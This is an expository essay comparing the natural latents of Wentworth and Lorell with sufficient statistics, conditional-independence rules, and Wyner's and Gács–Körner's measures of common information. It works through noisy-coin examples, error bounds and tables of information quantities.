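# Are natural latents new? Their overlap with sufficient statistics, exchangeability and common information

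## Natural latents and the claim that they are new

A natural latent is a hidden variable that explains all the dependence between two or more parts of the world, and that an observer can work out from any one of those parts alone. John Wentworth and David Lorell have developed the idea since 2023 as part of a research program on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. Two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so measuring either chunk reveals it. Once you know the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one chunk don't further help you guess the motions in the other.

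Parts of this resemble older work. Statistics has a theory of summaries that keep everything relevant in a body of data, and information theorists have had measures of what two variables have in common since the 1970s. People who know natural latents well have given different answers about how much the idea adds to these theories, and those answers make sense only with some definitions.

### Uncertainty in bits

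A random variable is a quantity that takes each of its possible values with some probability. A latent variable is one that a model includes but nobody observes directly, such as the unknown bias of a die.

Entropy measures how uncertain the value of a variable is:

H(X) = − Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads one time in ten has 0.469 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) = − Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(y|x) is the average uncertainty left in Y for someone who knows X. It is zero exactly when X determines Y.

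Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning the other:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. Its conditional form, I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z), measures how many bits X adds about Y once Z is known.

Two variables X1 and X2 are conditionally independent given Λ when p(x1,x2|λ) = p(x1|λ) p(x2|λ) for every value of Λ, or equivalently when I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0. For example, rolls of a loaded die are independent given the die's bias, but not when the bias is unknown. A run of sixes makes another six more likely to someone who doesn't know the bias, but doesn't change the prediction of someone who does.

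The last quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ ( P(x) / Q(x) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from P using a code designed for Q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as Q becomes a worse approximation of P.

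### Mediation and redundancy

When a modeler introduces a latent Λ over two observed variables, X1 and X2, the joint distribution of X1 and X2 is already fixed. The modeler chooses only the probabilities p(λ|x1,x2), which specify how Λ relates to X1 and X2.

Mediation is the condition that X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. Real cases satisfy it only roughly, so the definition needs an error term. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, draw each condition as a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which. They measure the failure of a condition by the KL divergence between the true distribution and the one that would follow from the diagram. For mediation this gives

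D( p(λ,x1,x2) ‖ p(λ) p(x1|λ) p(x2|λ) ) = I(X1;X2|Λ)

and the right-hand side is the mediation error. It counts the bits of dependence between X1 and X2 that Λ leaves unexplained.

Redundancy is the condition that an observer can recover Λ from X1 alone and also from X2 alone. It has a strict and a loose form. In the strict form, the errors are H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after observing X1 or X2. Wentworth and Lorell derive this from a diagram in which X1 sits between two copies of Λ. Two copies of the same variable can be independent given X1 only if X1 determines the variable's value, and the KL divergence for that diagram is exactly H(Λ|X1). A latent that satisfies mediation and this form of redundancy is called a deterministic natural latent because it is nearly a function of each observable.

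The loose form has the errors I(Λ;X1|X2) and I(Λ;X2|X1). It requires only that X1 provide almost no information about Λ beyond what X2 provides, and vice versa. A latent of this kind is a stochastic natural latent, and it may contain noise. For example, adding an unrelated coin flip to the temperature of the gas and treating the pair as one variable doesn't change the mediation error or either loose error, because the observations carry no information about the coin. It does raise both strict errors by 1 bit.

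Because I(Λ;X1|X2) is at most H(Λ|X2), every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one with errors no larger. The reverse direction is much harder to prove.

Every latent satisfies both conditions to within some error, so the phrase "approximate natural latent" means little without the size of the errors. For the temperature of a gas, the errors are small but not zero, because separate chunks give very nearly the same reading, and chunks that are far enough apart are very nearly independent given that reading. The errors also depend on how one divides the world into parts. A single roll of a loaded die reveals little about the loading, so treating each roll as a separate part gives poor redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell advise splitting 1,000 rolls into two batches of 500, each of which gives about the same estimate of the loading.

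Jenner, Lang and Chan objected to this dependence on the division in March 2023, before natural latents had their present definition. Their *Natural Abstractions* surveyed and criticized Wentworth's wider program, which holds that many different minds will settle on similar concepts. In one of their examples, two particles are always on the same side of a line, so their positions share information. Physicists often describe such a system by its center of mass and the distance between the particles, and those two quantities share no information.

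### A noisy copy

The smallest example that shows the difficulties has two coins. X1 is a fair coin flip, and X2 is a copy of X1 that shows the opposite face with probability 0.1. The coins show both heads or both tails with probability 0.45 each, and each kind of disagreement has probability 0.05. Each coin alone has 1 bit of entropy. Seeing one coin leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the other, so the mutual information is 0.531 bits. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) uses the same pair as a worked example. It is one of a series of online posts that connect natural latents with information theory.

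The table gives the errors, in bits, for five of the many possible latents over this pair. Each redundancy entry lists two errors, first for an observer who sees only X1, then for one who sees only X2.

| Latent Λ | Mediation error | Stochastic redundancy errors | Deterministic redundancy errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| An unrelated fair coin | 0.531 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
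| X1 itself | 0 | 0 and 0.469 | 0 and 0.469 |
| The pair (X1, X2) | 0 | 0.469 and 0.469 | 0.469 and 0.469 |
| X1 half the time at random, otherwise a blank | 0.266 | 0 and 0.234 | 1 and 1.234 |

The constant is perfectly redundant but explains none of the dependence between the coins. X1 explains all of it, but an observer of X2 cannot be sure of X1's value. The latent in the last row falls between the other two on the loose measure of redundancy and does very badly on the strict one, because the coins don't reveal whether the blank came up. No latent over this pair brings all the errors to zero. Any noise that lets every combination of values occur has this effect, which is why so much of the argument about natural latents concerns the size of errors.

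### Alice, Bob and the same predictions

Wentworth and Lorell introduce their conditions to answer a question about translation between two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who hold probabilities and update them on evidence. Each has learned a generative model, a full probabilistic account of how the observations arise. The two models assign the same probabilities to X1 and X2, but their latents may be unrelated, except that each latent mediates between X1 and X2 in its owner's model. The question is when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

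The noisy copy shows that two people can agree on every prediction and still use different hidden variables. Alice thinks X1 is the original and X2 the copy, so her hidden variable equals X1. Bob thinks X2 came first, so his equals X2. Both accounts give the same four probabilities, so no number of coin flips could distinguish them, and both latents have zero mediation error. Yet knowing the value of Bob's variable still leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell trace the general problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who popularized the point that theories with identical predictions can have quite different internal structures.

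But they also cite several signs that concepts do converge in practice. Children learn new words from a handful of examples. Neural networks seem to contain representations of concepts that people use, and researchers can often merge separately trained networks. They say a guarantee is still missing, and they want one for translation between people and AI systems and for science, where Newton's concepts had to survive the arrival of general relativity.

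The main result of the 2025 paper is that Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent is a natural latent, and a version of the result allows for errors. An earlier version of the argument, *Minimal motivation of natural latents* (2024), used the loose form of redundancy and reached the weaker conclusion that Alice's latent is a stochastic function of Bob's, meaning that Bob's latent fixes the probabilities for hers but not its value. The 2025 paper uses the strict form and concludes that Alice's latent is an ordinary function of Bob's.

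Natural latents are meant to describe more than coins and gases. An earlier post that shares the paper's main title, *Natural Latents*, treats individual dogs as the observables and the general properties of dogs as the latent between them. If that is right, the word "dog" is easy to learn because it names something that nearly every observer already has. In *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), from the same series as the coin example, Alice and Bob watch one room through cameras in opposite corners, and the latent is whatever is in the room. The mediation error is the agreement between the two feeds that the shared concept does not explain. The redundancy error is what Bob's feed would add about the concept for someone who has already seen Alice's.

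### Who has claimed what

Wentworth's earlier theorems dealt with limits. One of them, the telephone theorem, describes which information survives along an endless chain of variables, each depending on the one before. Jenner and colleagues objected that the concepts people care about apply at finite distances. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out that information long before it could reach another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, replying that finite approximations were "clearly the right way to go" and that he had been working on them for a couple of months. When he presented the mathematics of natural latents later that year, he wrote that the new framework handled approximation well and that this had been a major missing piece. In this context, the remark compares the framework with his own earlier work, not with information theory.

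The 2025 paper goes further, although its wording is careful. In the abstract, Wentworth and Lorell write that, "crucially for practical application", their theorems are robust to error in the natural latent conditions. Those conditions are mediation and redundancy, and do not include the assumption that Alice and Bob make identical predictions. When readers asked about that assumption online, the reply was that the theorems are not always robust to error in it. In the conclusion, they write that the natural latent conditions offer "any mathematical foothold at all" on problems of this kind.

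The paper has five references: Quine's article, a paper on finding interpretable features in language models, a blog post on merging models, a paper on the convergence of neural representations, and Judea Pearl's textbook on causality. None of them concerns common information or sufficient statistics. This omission makes it harder for readers to see how the mathematics relates to earlier work, but it is weak evidence that Wentworth and Lorell are claiming priority. They expect readers to know mediation already, and say only that redundancy is "probably less familiar". Unfamiliarity with earlier work can't fully explain the omission, since one of Wentworth's earlier projects was a generalization of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, a classical result about sufficient statistics.

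Jenner and colleagues had made this criticism of the whole program two and a half years earlier. Under the heading "Little engagement with existing work", they asked for a clear statement of which parts were new and which were new framings of known ideas. One of them stood by the critiques in a later review of their post. Their own list of neighboring fields included the information bottleneck, a method for compressing one variable while keeping what it reveals about another, and partial information decomposition, which splits the information that two variables carry about a third into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Wentworth told them that the decomposition was no use to him because it deals with small systems. Their list, too, omits common information, which turned out to be the existing idea closest to natural latents.

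*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* made that connection in mid-2026. It argues that information theory has two established measures of common information, one from Péter Gács and János Körner in 1973 and one from Aaron Wyner in 1975, and that the theory of natural latents is about the gap between them. It says that information theory had exactly characterized the natural latent conditions some fifty years earlier, and that most of the remaining work was noticing this and translating. The author adds that, as far as they could tell, nobody had previously linked the trade-off between the two errors to Wyner's measure. One commenter welcomed the link to classical theory and pointed to a related machine-learning method, CorEx, by Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan, which searches for latents with a small mediation error.

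A former scientist who read the 2023 mathematics did not see precedents as the issue. This reader called it "blindingly obvious" that variables like pressure and temperature exist and are basically unique, because scientists rely on this all the time, but had never seen a proof.

### Four things that can be new

These statements conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things, one of which is the definition. Conditional independence and the idea of a variable that two people can each compute are both old, but a definition that requires a single latent to satisfy both conditions could still be new. To show that it is not, one would need an earlier text that imposes the same two conditions, preferably with the same measures of error. The 2026 claim about fifty-year-old results is mostly about the definition.

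A theorem built on old definitions can still be new, but it may also be a known theorem with its variables renamed. Renaming is a real possibility here because the diagrams translate easily into statements about entropy. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a comment on the 2025 paper, gives a second proof of that paper's central theorem in a few lines of standard entropy inequalities, without diagrams. The short proof does not show that the theorem is old, but it does mean that a search for precedents has to cover information theory as well as the literature on Bayes nets.

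Whether an error bound is new is a separate question from whether the exact theorem is new, since someone may have proved the exact theorem decades ago without asking how it degrades when its conditions hold only approximately. A theorem about exact natural latents is almost no use for the noisy copy, where the only exact mediators fail redundancy and the only perfectly redundant latents explain none of the dependence between the variables. That case needs an inequality that limits how many bits the conclusion can fail by, given how many bits mediation and redundancy fail by. Such a bound can still be too loose to be informative. For example, an upper bound of 1.2 bits on the uncertainty about a coin flip adds nothing, because that uncertainty is never more than 1 bit.

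Finally, a question can be new even if the mathematics that answers it is old. Gács and Körner asked what two parties can extract from correlated data, and Wyner asked what it takes to simulate the correlation. None of them asked whether one mind's concepts translate into another's. Wentworth and Lorell's remark about a foothold is best read as a claim about the question, so it would hold even if every formula in the paper had a precedent. Such precedents would defeat their claim of robustness, however, because that claim is about bounds.

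## Latents that explain a dependence: conditional independence and Wyner's common information

Mediation, the older of the two conditions on a natural latent, is conditional independence given an unobserved variable. Scientists have explained correlations this way for more than a century. *Universal Features for High-Dimensional Learning and Inference* (Huang, Makur and colleagues, 2024) traces latent variable models back to the factor analysis of Charles Spearman, who attributed the correlations between pupils' marks in different subjects to a general ability that no test measures directly.

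The rules for reasoning about conditional independence are old too. Dawid (1979), in *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory*, showed that a few simple properties of it provide a framework for much of statistical inference. In the 1980s Judea Pearl and Azaria Paz used the same properties as axioms for reasoning with graphs. Apart from symmetry there are three, which hold for any variables A, B, C and Z:

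- Decomposition: if A is independent of the pair (B, C) given Z, then A is independent of B given Z.
- Weak union: under the same assumption, A is independent of B given C and Z.
- Contraction: if A is independent of B given Z, and independent of C given B and Z, then A is independent of the pair (B, C) given Z.

All three follow from the chain rule for mutual information:

I(A;B,C|Z) = I(A;B|Z) + I(A;C|B,Z)

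None of these quantities can be negative. If the left side is zero, both terms on the right are zero, which gives decomposition and weak union. If both terms on the right are zero, so is the left side, which gives contraction. The equation also holds when the terms are not zero, so it bounds the errors when the independences are only approximate. Decomposition and weak union never increase an error, and contraction adds two errors. Kenig (2023) writes the rules as inequalities of this kind in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models*.

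### Diagrams that hold approximately

The KL divergence with which Wentworth and Lorell compare a distribution with the factorization P(Λ) P(X1|Λ) P(X2|Λ) works for any Bayes net. List the variables in an order that makes every arrow point forward, and the chain rule splits the divergence into one term per variable:

D( P ‖ ∏ P(Xi | parents of Xi) ) = Σ I( Xi ; earlier variables | parents of Xi )

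Each term is the number of bits that the omitted earlier variables would add to a prediction of Xi. For mediation, in the order Λ, X1, X2, only X2 has an omitted earlier variable, X1, so the sum is I(X1;X2|Λ). The chain X1 → Λ → X2 and its reverse have the same error, so the arrows do not represent causal claims.

Wentworth and Lorell published most of their rules for combining such diagrams in a 2023 post, *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*. Four of these rules matter for the theory of natural latents.

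The Frankenstein rule builds a hybrid of two diagrams over the same variables. If a single ordering makes the arrows of both diagrams point forward, a modeler can take each variable's incoming arrows from either diagram, and the hybrid's error is at most the sum of the two original errors. This holds because each variable's term in the error depends only on that variable's own parents, so the hybrid's error is a selection of terms from the two originals, and the leftover terms are never negative. Adding up only the selected terms gives a tighter bound, which the 2023 post also states. The smallest interesting case has three variables, A, B and C. One diagram omits the arrow from B to C and has error I(B;C|A), and the other omits the arrow from A to B and has error I(A;B). The hybrid omits both arrows and has error I(A;B) + I(B;C|A) = I(B;A,C), which is the contraction rule for conditional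 independence when both original errors are zero.

Under factorization transfer, if a distribution Q fits a diagram exactly and D(P‖Q) is at most ε, then the distribution P fits the same diagram to within ε. Suppose someone models the noisy copy as two independent coins that each land heads 60% of the time. The divergence of the true distribution from this model is 0.590 bits, of which 0.531 come from the dependence that the model ignores and 0.059 from the wrong bias. Replacing the model's probabilities for each coin with the true ones removes the 0.059 bits and leaves 0.531, which is the true distribution's error on the diagram. Textbooks use the same calculation to show that the best-fitting Bayes net of a given shape takes its conditional probabilities from the data. In the exact version of the rule, ε is zero and P and Q are the same distribution, so the rule adds nothing. The 2023 post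 calls this version "quite trivial".

Under the bookkeeping rule, if every distribution that fits one diagram also fits another, then the second diagram's error is no larger than the first's. The proof applies factorization transfer to the distribution that the first diagram implies, which must also fit the second. In October 2024, this single rule replaced the list of separate bookkeeping rules in the 2023 post. One of those rules, about reordering a group of fully connected variables, was wrong in general, although it does hold when no arrows enter the group from outside.

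The 2025 paper adds the dangly bit lemma. If X nearly determines Y, attaching an extra copy of Y to X in any diagram increases the error by at most H(Y|X). For example, suppose the temperature of a gas mediates between two chunks with a small error, and the state of the first chunk nearly determines a thermometer reading. Attaching the reading to that chunk then gives a diagram whose error is at most the mediation error plus the entropy of the reading given the chunk. The bound holds because the added error is the information the rest of the diagram provides about Y beyond what X provides, which can't exceed H(Y|X).

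All four rules therefore follow from just the chain rule and the fact that information quantities are never negative. At least one had already appeared in the graphical-models literature. Kenig (2021), in *Approximate Implication with d-Separation*, studied Bayes nets whose defining independences hold only approximately, as they do when an algorithm extracts the net from data. D-separation is a test on the arrows of a diagram that finds every conditional independence the diagram guarantees. A net is defined by one independence for each variable, and Kenig proved that the error in any independence found by d-separation is at most the sum of the errors in those defining independences. That sum equals Wentworth and Lorell's divergence. The 2023 post, published two and a half years later, lists the same guarantee among its bookkeeping rules.

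The bookkeeping rule goes slightly further than this guarantee because it covers a whole diagram. Applying Kenig's bound to each variable of the second diagram and adding the results could multiply the error by the number of variables. The improvement is useful, but its proof takes only a few lines, and it isn't enough on its own to support the claim that these theorems are robust to error.

Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, thought some of the rules "quite non-obvious" and asked whether they could be fully classified. A complete finite list probably doesn't exist. As Kenig recounts, Milan Studený proved that no finite set of rules generates every valid implication between conditional independence statements, and a Bayes net can express any one of these statements.

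Some valid rules also have no approximate version. One is the intersection rule, which holds when every combination of values has positive probability. Under this rule, if A is independent of B given C, and of C given B, then A is independent of the pair (B, C). Kenig proved that no constant multiple of the errors in the two premises bounds the error in the conclusion. The core of the counterexample is three fair bits that nearly always agree. If each of the six patterns in which they disagree has probability 0.001, the premises have errors of 0.013 bits each, yet A shares 0.975 bits of information with the pair. Undirected graphical models rely on the intersection rule, so they have no guarantee like the one for Bayes nets.

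This failure is good for natural latents. With Λ as A and the observables as B and C, the two errors are exactly the stochastic redundancy errors. If small redundancy errors forced Λ to carry almost no information, no variable could be both nearly redundant and informative in a noisy world.

### The simplest complete explanation

Many latents can explain the same dependence, and some are much more complicated than others. Wyner's 1975 measure of common information is the least information about the observables that any exact mediator can carry:

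C(X1;X2) = min I(Λ;X1,X2), over all Λ with I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0

Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, motivate such measures with two sets of images, airplanes and unicorns, all against a blue sky. Intuitively, the common information should be the number of bits needed to describe the sky. Wyner's formula matches this intuition when X1 and X2 each consist of a private part and a shared part V, with all three parts independent. The minimum is then H(V).

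Wyner showed that this number is the solution to two practical problems. In the first, two machines that cannot communicate receive the same string of random bits, and each can also generate its own. One prints a long list of values of X1 and the other a list of values of X2, and the paired lists should look like independent draws from the real joint distribution. C(X1;X2) is the smallest number of shared bits per pair that makes this possible, provided that the divergence per pair only has to shrink toward zero as the lists grow. Yu and Tan report that the answer is the same under a stricter standard, where the total divergence must vanish. Matching the distribution exactly can require more shared bits, as it does for the noisy copy.

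The second question comes from a communication network that Wyner had studied with Robert Gray. A sender compresses both lists into three messages. Two receivers share one message, and each also gets a private one. One receiver must reconstruct the X1 list and the other the X2 list. The three messages together need at least H(X1,X2) bits per pair. The sender can reach this minimum by putting everything into the shared message. The question is how short the shared message can be without raising the total, and the answer is again C(X1;X2).

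The connection with natural latents is closer than the definition suggests. Using the chain rule twice gives, for any latent at all,

I(Λ;X1,X2) = I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1)

For an exact mediator, the subtracted term is zero, so the mediator's information about the two variables exceeds their mutual information by the sum of its two stochastic redundancy errors. Wyner's minimization therefore finds the exact mediator with the smallest total redundancy error, although redundancy appears in neither the definition nor the two practical questions.

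### Many mediators for one noisy copy

Wyner solved the noisy-copy case in closed form. The best mediator is a hidden fair bit that neither coin copies perfectly. X1 and X2 are separate copies of it, each showing the opposite face with probability a. The two coins disagree when exactly one copy is wrong, so 2a(1 − a) must equal 0.1, which gives a = 0.053. Write h(a) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. The information that the hidden bit carries is then

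C = 1 + h(0.1) − 2h(0.053) = 1 + 0.469 − 0.596 = 0.873 bits

The coins' mutual information is only 0.531 bits, so even the simplest latent that fully explains their dependence carries 0.342 bits more than that. By the identity above, this excess is the sum of the hidden bit's two redundancy errors, which are 0.171 bits each.

X1 and X2 are exact mediators too, and a continuous family of others lies between them. A hidden bit that X1 copies with error rate a and X2 copies with error rate b is an exact mediator whenever a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = 0.1. As a increases from 0 to 0.1, the hidden bit changes from X1 to Wyner's bit and then to X2. The table shows three members of this family and then a latent that is not an exact mediator. All figures are in bits, and the first redundancy error in each row is for an observer who sees only X1.

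| Latent Λ | Information about both coins | Mediation error | Stochastic redundancy errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X1 itself | 1.000 | 0 | 0 and 0.469 |
| Hidden bit, error rates 0.02 and 0.083 | 0.914 | 0 | 0.055 and 0.328 |
| Wyner's hidden bit, error rates 0.053 and 0.053 | 0.873 | 0 | 0.171 and 0.171 |
| Bit that matches both coins 85% of the time | 0.621 | 0.090 | 0.090 and 0.090 |

Mediation alone does not single out a latent. Wentworth and Lorell build on this, arguing that because Bob can always choose X1 or X2 as his latent, Alice can be certain of translation only if each coin alone determines her latent.

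Choosing the mediator with the least information does not remove the problem. Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent the minimal mediator, meaning that every other mediator determines it. Wyner's bit has the least information, but not every other mediator determines it. X1 is also an exact mediator, and someone who knows only X1 still has h(0.053) = 0.298 bits of uncertainty about Wyner's bit.

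### Allowing some unexplained dependence

Wyner's 1975 paper also considered latents that leave part of the dependence unexplained, a relaxation that Sula and Gastpar (2019) take up in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*. The relaxed problem minimizes the same information I(Λ;X1,X2) but allows a mediation error of up to γ, so γ = 0 gives the original problem. As γ grows, the minimum falls continuously along a convex curve, and it is never below I(X1;X2) − γ. *Common Information Components Analysis* (2020) adds that the minimum is zero exactly when γ is at least I(X1;X2), in which case a constant latent is enough.

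In the Gray–Wyner network, the mediation error is the number of bits per pair by which the total transmission exceeds H(X1,X2), because the two private messages repeat any dependence the shared message misses. The relaxed problem is to find how much shorter the shared message can be if the sender accepts these extra bits.

Such problems are hard to solve because a mixture of exact mediators may not be exact. Suppose a hidden coin flip decides whether Λ equals X1 or X2. Both options are exact mediators, but the mixture has a mediation error of 0.004 bits because Λ does not reveal which variable it copied. The set of exact mediators is therefore not convex, and the usual optimization methods are not guaranteed to find the minimum. Sula and Gastpar found a closed form for Gaussian variables. Gray and Wyner conjectured a formula for the noisy copy in 1974, and Yu (2022) finally proved it in *Gray–Wyner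 and Mutual Information Regions for Doubly Symmetric Binary Sources*.

The last row of the table comes from that formula. Its latent is a fair bit that matches both coins with probability 0.85, and matches only X1, only X2 or neither with probability 0.05 each. Allowing 0.090 bits of unexplained dependence reduces the information needed from 0.873 to 0.621 bits. It also nearly halves both stochastic redundancy errors. The two coins and this latent are three fair bits of the kind in Kenig's counterexample, with probability 0.025 for each of the six outcomes in which the bits are not all equal.

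By the identity above, the relaxed problem amounts to minimizing the sum of the stochastic redundancy errors for a given mediation error. Wyner posed this trade-off between mediation and redundancy in 1975, though in other terms. His problem does not measure deterministic redundancy, on which the last latent is worse than Wyner's bit. Observing either coin leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the last latent, compared with 0.298 about Wyner's bit.

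## Latents that each observer can compute: Gács–Körner common information

Wyner kept mediation exact and accepted whatever redundancy errors followed. Two years earlier, in 1973, Péter Gács and János Körner had taken the opposite course and asked only what both observers can compute. Their common information is the entropy of the largest variable that X1 and X2 each determine:

K(X1;X2) = max H(Λ), over all Λ with H(Λ|X1) = H(Λ|X2) = 0

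The constraint is deterministic redundancy with both errors at zero. Mediation plays no part in it.

Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, give the example of two perception systems from different manufacturers that watch the same road junction. System A labels a passing sedan a car, while System B has separate labels for sedans and SUVs. A third system has to translate each system's label into a shared set of labels, and the two translations must always agree. Labeling everything an "object" would meet that requirement but carry no information. The finest labeling that works is light vehicle, heavy vehicle and person, and K is the entropy of that labeling.

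### The label of a connected component

If X1 and X2 take finitely many values, K can be found from a graph. The graph has one dot for each value of X1 and one for each value of X2, and a line joins two dots if that pair of values has positive probability. If Λ = f(X1) = g(X2), then f and g must give the same value at the two ends of every line. Λ is therefore constant on each connected component, meaning each set of dots linked by paths of lines.

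Both observers can also compute the component label, since each can look up which component their own value belongs to. The label is therefore the finest common variable, meaning that every other common variable is a function of it, and K is its entropy. It is unique up to renaming. Every exact mediator determines the label, which is the simplest case of the theorem about Alice's and Bob's latents.

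When X1 and X2 each consist of a private part and a shared part V, all independent, the graph has one component for each value of V, so K is H(V), which equals Wyner's common information. In a second example from Karakasis and Saad, A, B and C are independent fair bits. X1 is 1 if A and B are both 1 and 0 otherwise, and X2 is 1 if A and C are both 1 and 0 otherwise. The bit A makes X1 and X2 dependent, with 0.074 bits of mutual information, but K is zero because all four pairs of values are possible and the graph therefore has only one component.

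The identity that linked Wyner's measure to redundancy also applies here. When both redundancy errors are zero, it reduces to

I(Λ;X1,X2) = I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2|Λ)

This shows that K never exceeds the mutual information and that, among perfectly redundant latents, the largest has the smallest mediation error. This makes the problem the mirror image of Wyner's.

The stochastic form of redundancy lets Λ contain noise, but in the exact case this doesn't let Λ carry more information about the pair. If I(Λ;X1|X2) and I(Λ;X2|X1) are both zero, then p(λ|x1) = p(λ|x2) for every possible pair, so these probabilities stay the same along every line of the graph and depend only on the component. Λ is then a noisy function of the component label. Yu and Tan credit Rudolf Ahlswede and Körner with the resulting formula, in which the most information that such a Λ can carry about the pair is again K.

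The construction extends to more than two observables. Karakasis and Saad report a result by Tyagi and colleagues that this can be done one variable at a time, by taking the common part of the first two, then the common part of that and the third, and so on. The final variable has at least as much entropy as any other variable that every observable determines.

### What one percent of noise does

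K depends only on which pairs are possible and on the total probability of each component, so a rare pair that joins two components has the same effect as a common one. Let X1 be a fair bit, and let X2 be a copy of X1 that is replaced by an independent fair bit with probability ε. The replacement matches X1 half the time, so this is the same as flipping the copy with probability ε/2. The noisy-copy example has a flipping probability of 0.1, so its ε is 0.2. All information quantities in the table are in bits.

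| Probability of replacement, ε | Probability that the bits differ | Gács–Körner common information | Mutual information | Wyner common information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.714 | 0.942 |
| 0.2 (the noisy copy) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

Adding one percent noise removes all of the Gács–Körner common information but less than a twentieth of the mutual information, and it barely changes Wyner's common information. According to *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014), Wyner's common information is a uniformly continuous function of the joint distribution, while Gács and Körner's is discontinuous.

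The errors of a natural latent change less abruptly. In the second row, X1 is still an exact mediator, and an observer of X2 has only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it. X1 is therefore a natural latent to within 0.045 bits, even though the pair's exact common part is a constant. Similarly, Kenig's three nearly identical bits have small stochastic redundancy errors, yet K is zero for any two of them.

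### Maximal correlation

The graph argument needs variables with finitely many values. In 1975 Hans Witsenhausen used a different quantity to settle the question more generally. The maximal correlation of X1 and X2 is the highest correlation that anyone can get by transforming each variable separately:

ρ*(X1;X2) = sup E[f(X1) g(X2)], over functions f and g with mean 0 and variance 1

Suppose both observers can compute some Λ that isn't constant. Then some event about Λ has probability strictly between 0 and 1. Both observers can compute the variable that is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, and can shift and rescale it to have mean 0 and variance 1. The resulting variable's correlation with itself is 1, so the maximal correlation is 1. Therefore, if the maximal correlation is below 1, the only variables both observers can compute are constants.

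For two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the maximal correlation is |ρ|, because transforming each variable separately cannot make them more strongly correlated. Unless one variable is an exact linear function of the other, |ρ| is below 1 and the pair has no common part. The mutual information, −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), still grows without bound as |ρ| approaches 1, and is 2.83 bits at ρ = 0.99.

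Conversely, a maximal correlation of 1 guarantees a common variable that isn't constant under mild conditions, for instance if at least one variable has finitely many values. Karakasis and Saad add that the functions with correlation 1 may reveal only a coarser version of the common part. For finite variables, the maximal correlation is the second-largest singular value of the matrix with entries p(x1,x2)/√(p(x1)p(x2)). In the table it equals 1 − ε, so it declines gradually from 1 to 0.8, while K drops to zero immediately.

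### More data of the same kind does not help

The brittleness remains even if the observers only have to agree with high probability. *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling* (Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran, 2012) recounts Gács and Körner's original problem, in which one observer gets a long list of independent draws of X1 and the other gets the matching draws of X2. Each computes a result from their own list, and the two results must agree with high probability. Gács and Körner proved that the results can contain at most as many bits per draw as the entropy of the component label, the same limit as when agreement must be certain.

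The reason is that maximal correlation doesn't increase when we go from a single pair to a list of independent pairs. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a million tosses from the noisy-copy example, and each must compute one fair bit, U for Alice and V for Bob, written as +1 or −1. The probability that the bits differ is (1 − E[UV])/2, and E[UV] is at most 0.8, so they differ at least 10% of the time. Alice and Bob can achieve this minimum by each reporting their first coin. If they each report the majority of their tosses instead, they differ about 20% of the time on long lists. Razenshteyn (2011), in *Common information revisited*, proves a quantitative version of the Gács–Körner theorem.

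Pooling observations makes a latent more redundant only if the latent persists across them. Wentworth and Lorell advise splitting 1,000 rolls of a loaded die into two batches, and there more data does improve redundancy. The same loading lies behind every roll, so a longer batch gives a better estimate of it. Each pair of coins, by contrast, is a fresh draw, so the next pair gives no information about it.

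Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran object that K doesn't count information that is almost common. K is zero for a connected graph, even if deleting a few improbable lines would break it into many sizable components. Their remedy, assisted common information, adds a helper who sees both lists and sends each observer a short message.

### Functions that almost agree

Others relaxed the redundancy condition directly. Salamatian, Cohen and Médard (2016), in *Maximum Entropy Functions*, wanted a cheap way to compress two correlated sources that cannot communicate. If the sources have a common part, only one of them needs to send it. If they have an almost common part, a helper node can correct the occasional disagreement. Their problem is to choose functions f and g that solve

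maximize H(f(X1)), subject to H(f(X1)|g(X2)) ≤ δ

The constraint is loosest when g keeps everything in X2, so it reduces to H(f(X1)|X2) ≤ δ. This is the deterministic redundancy condition with error 0 for X1 and at most δ for X2.

In one of their examples, X1 and X2 each take values from 1 to 4, and either both are in {1, 2} or both are in {3, 4}. The eight possible pairs are equally likely, and K is 1 bit. Adding a rare pair, X1 = 2 with X2 = 3, joins the two components and reduces K to zero. If that pair has probability 0.01, an observer of X2 has 0.061 bits of uncertainty about which half X1 is in, so a tolerance of 0.061 bits recovers the lost bit.

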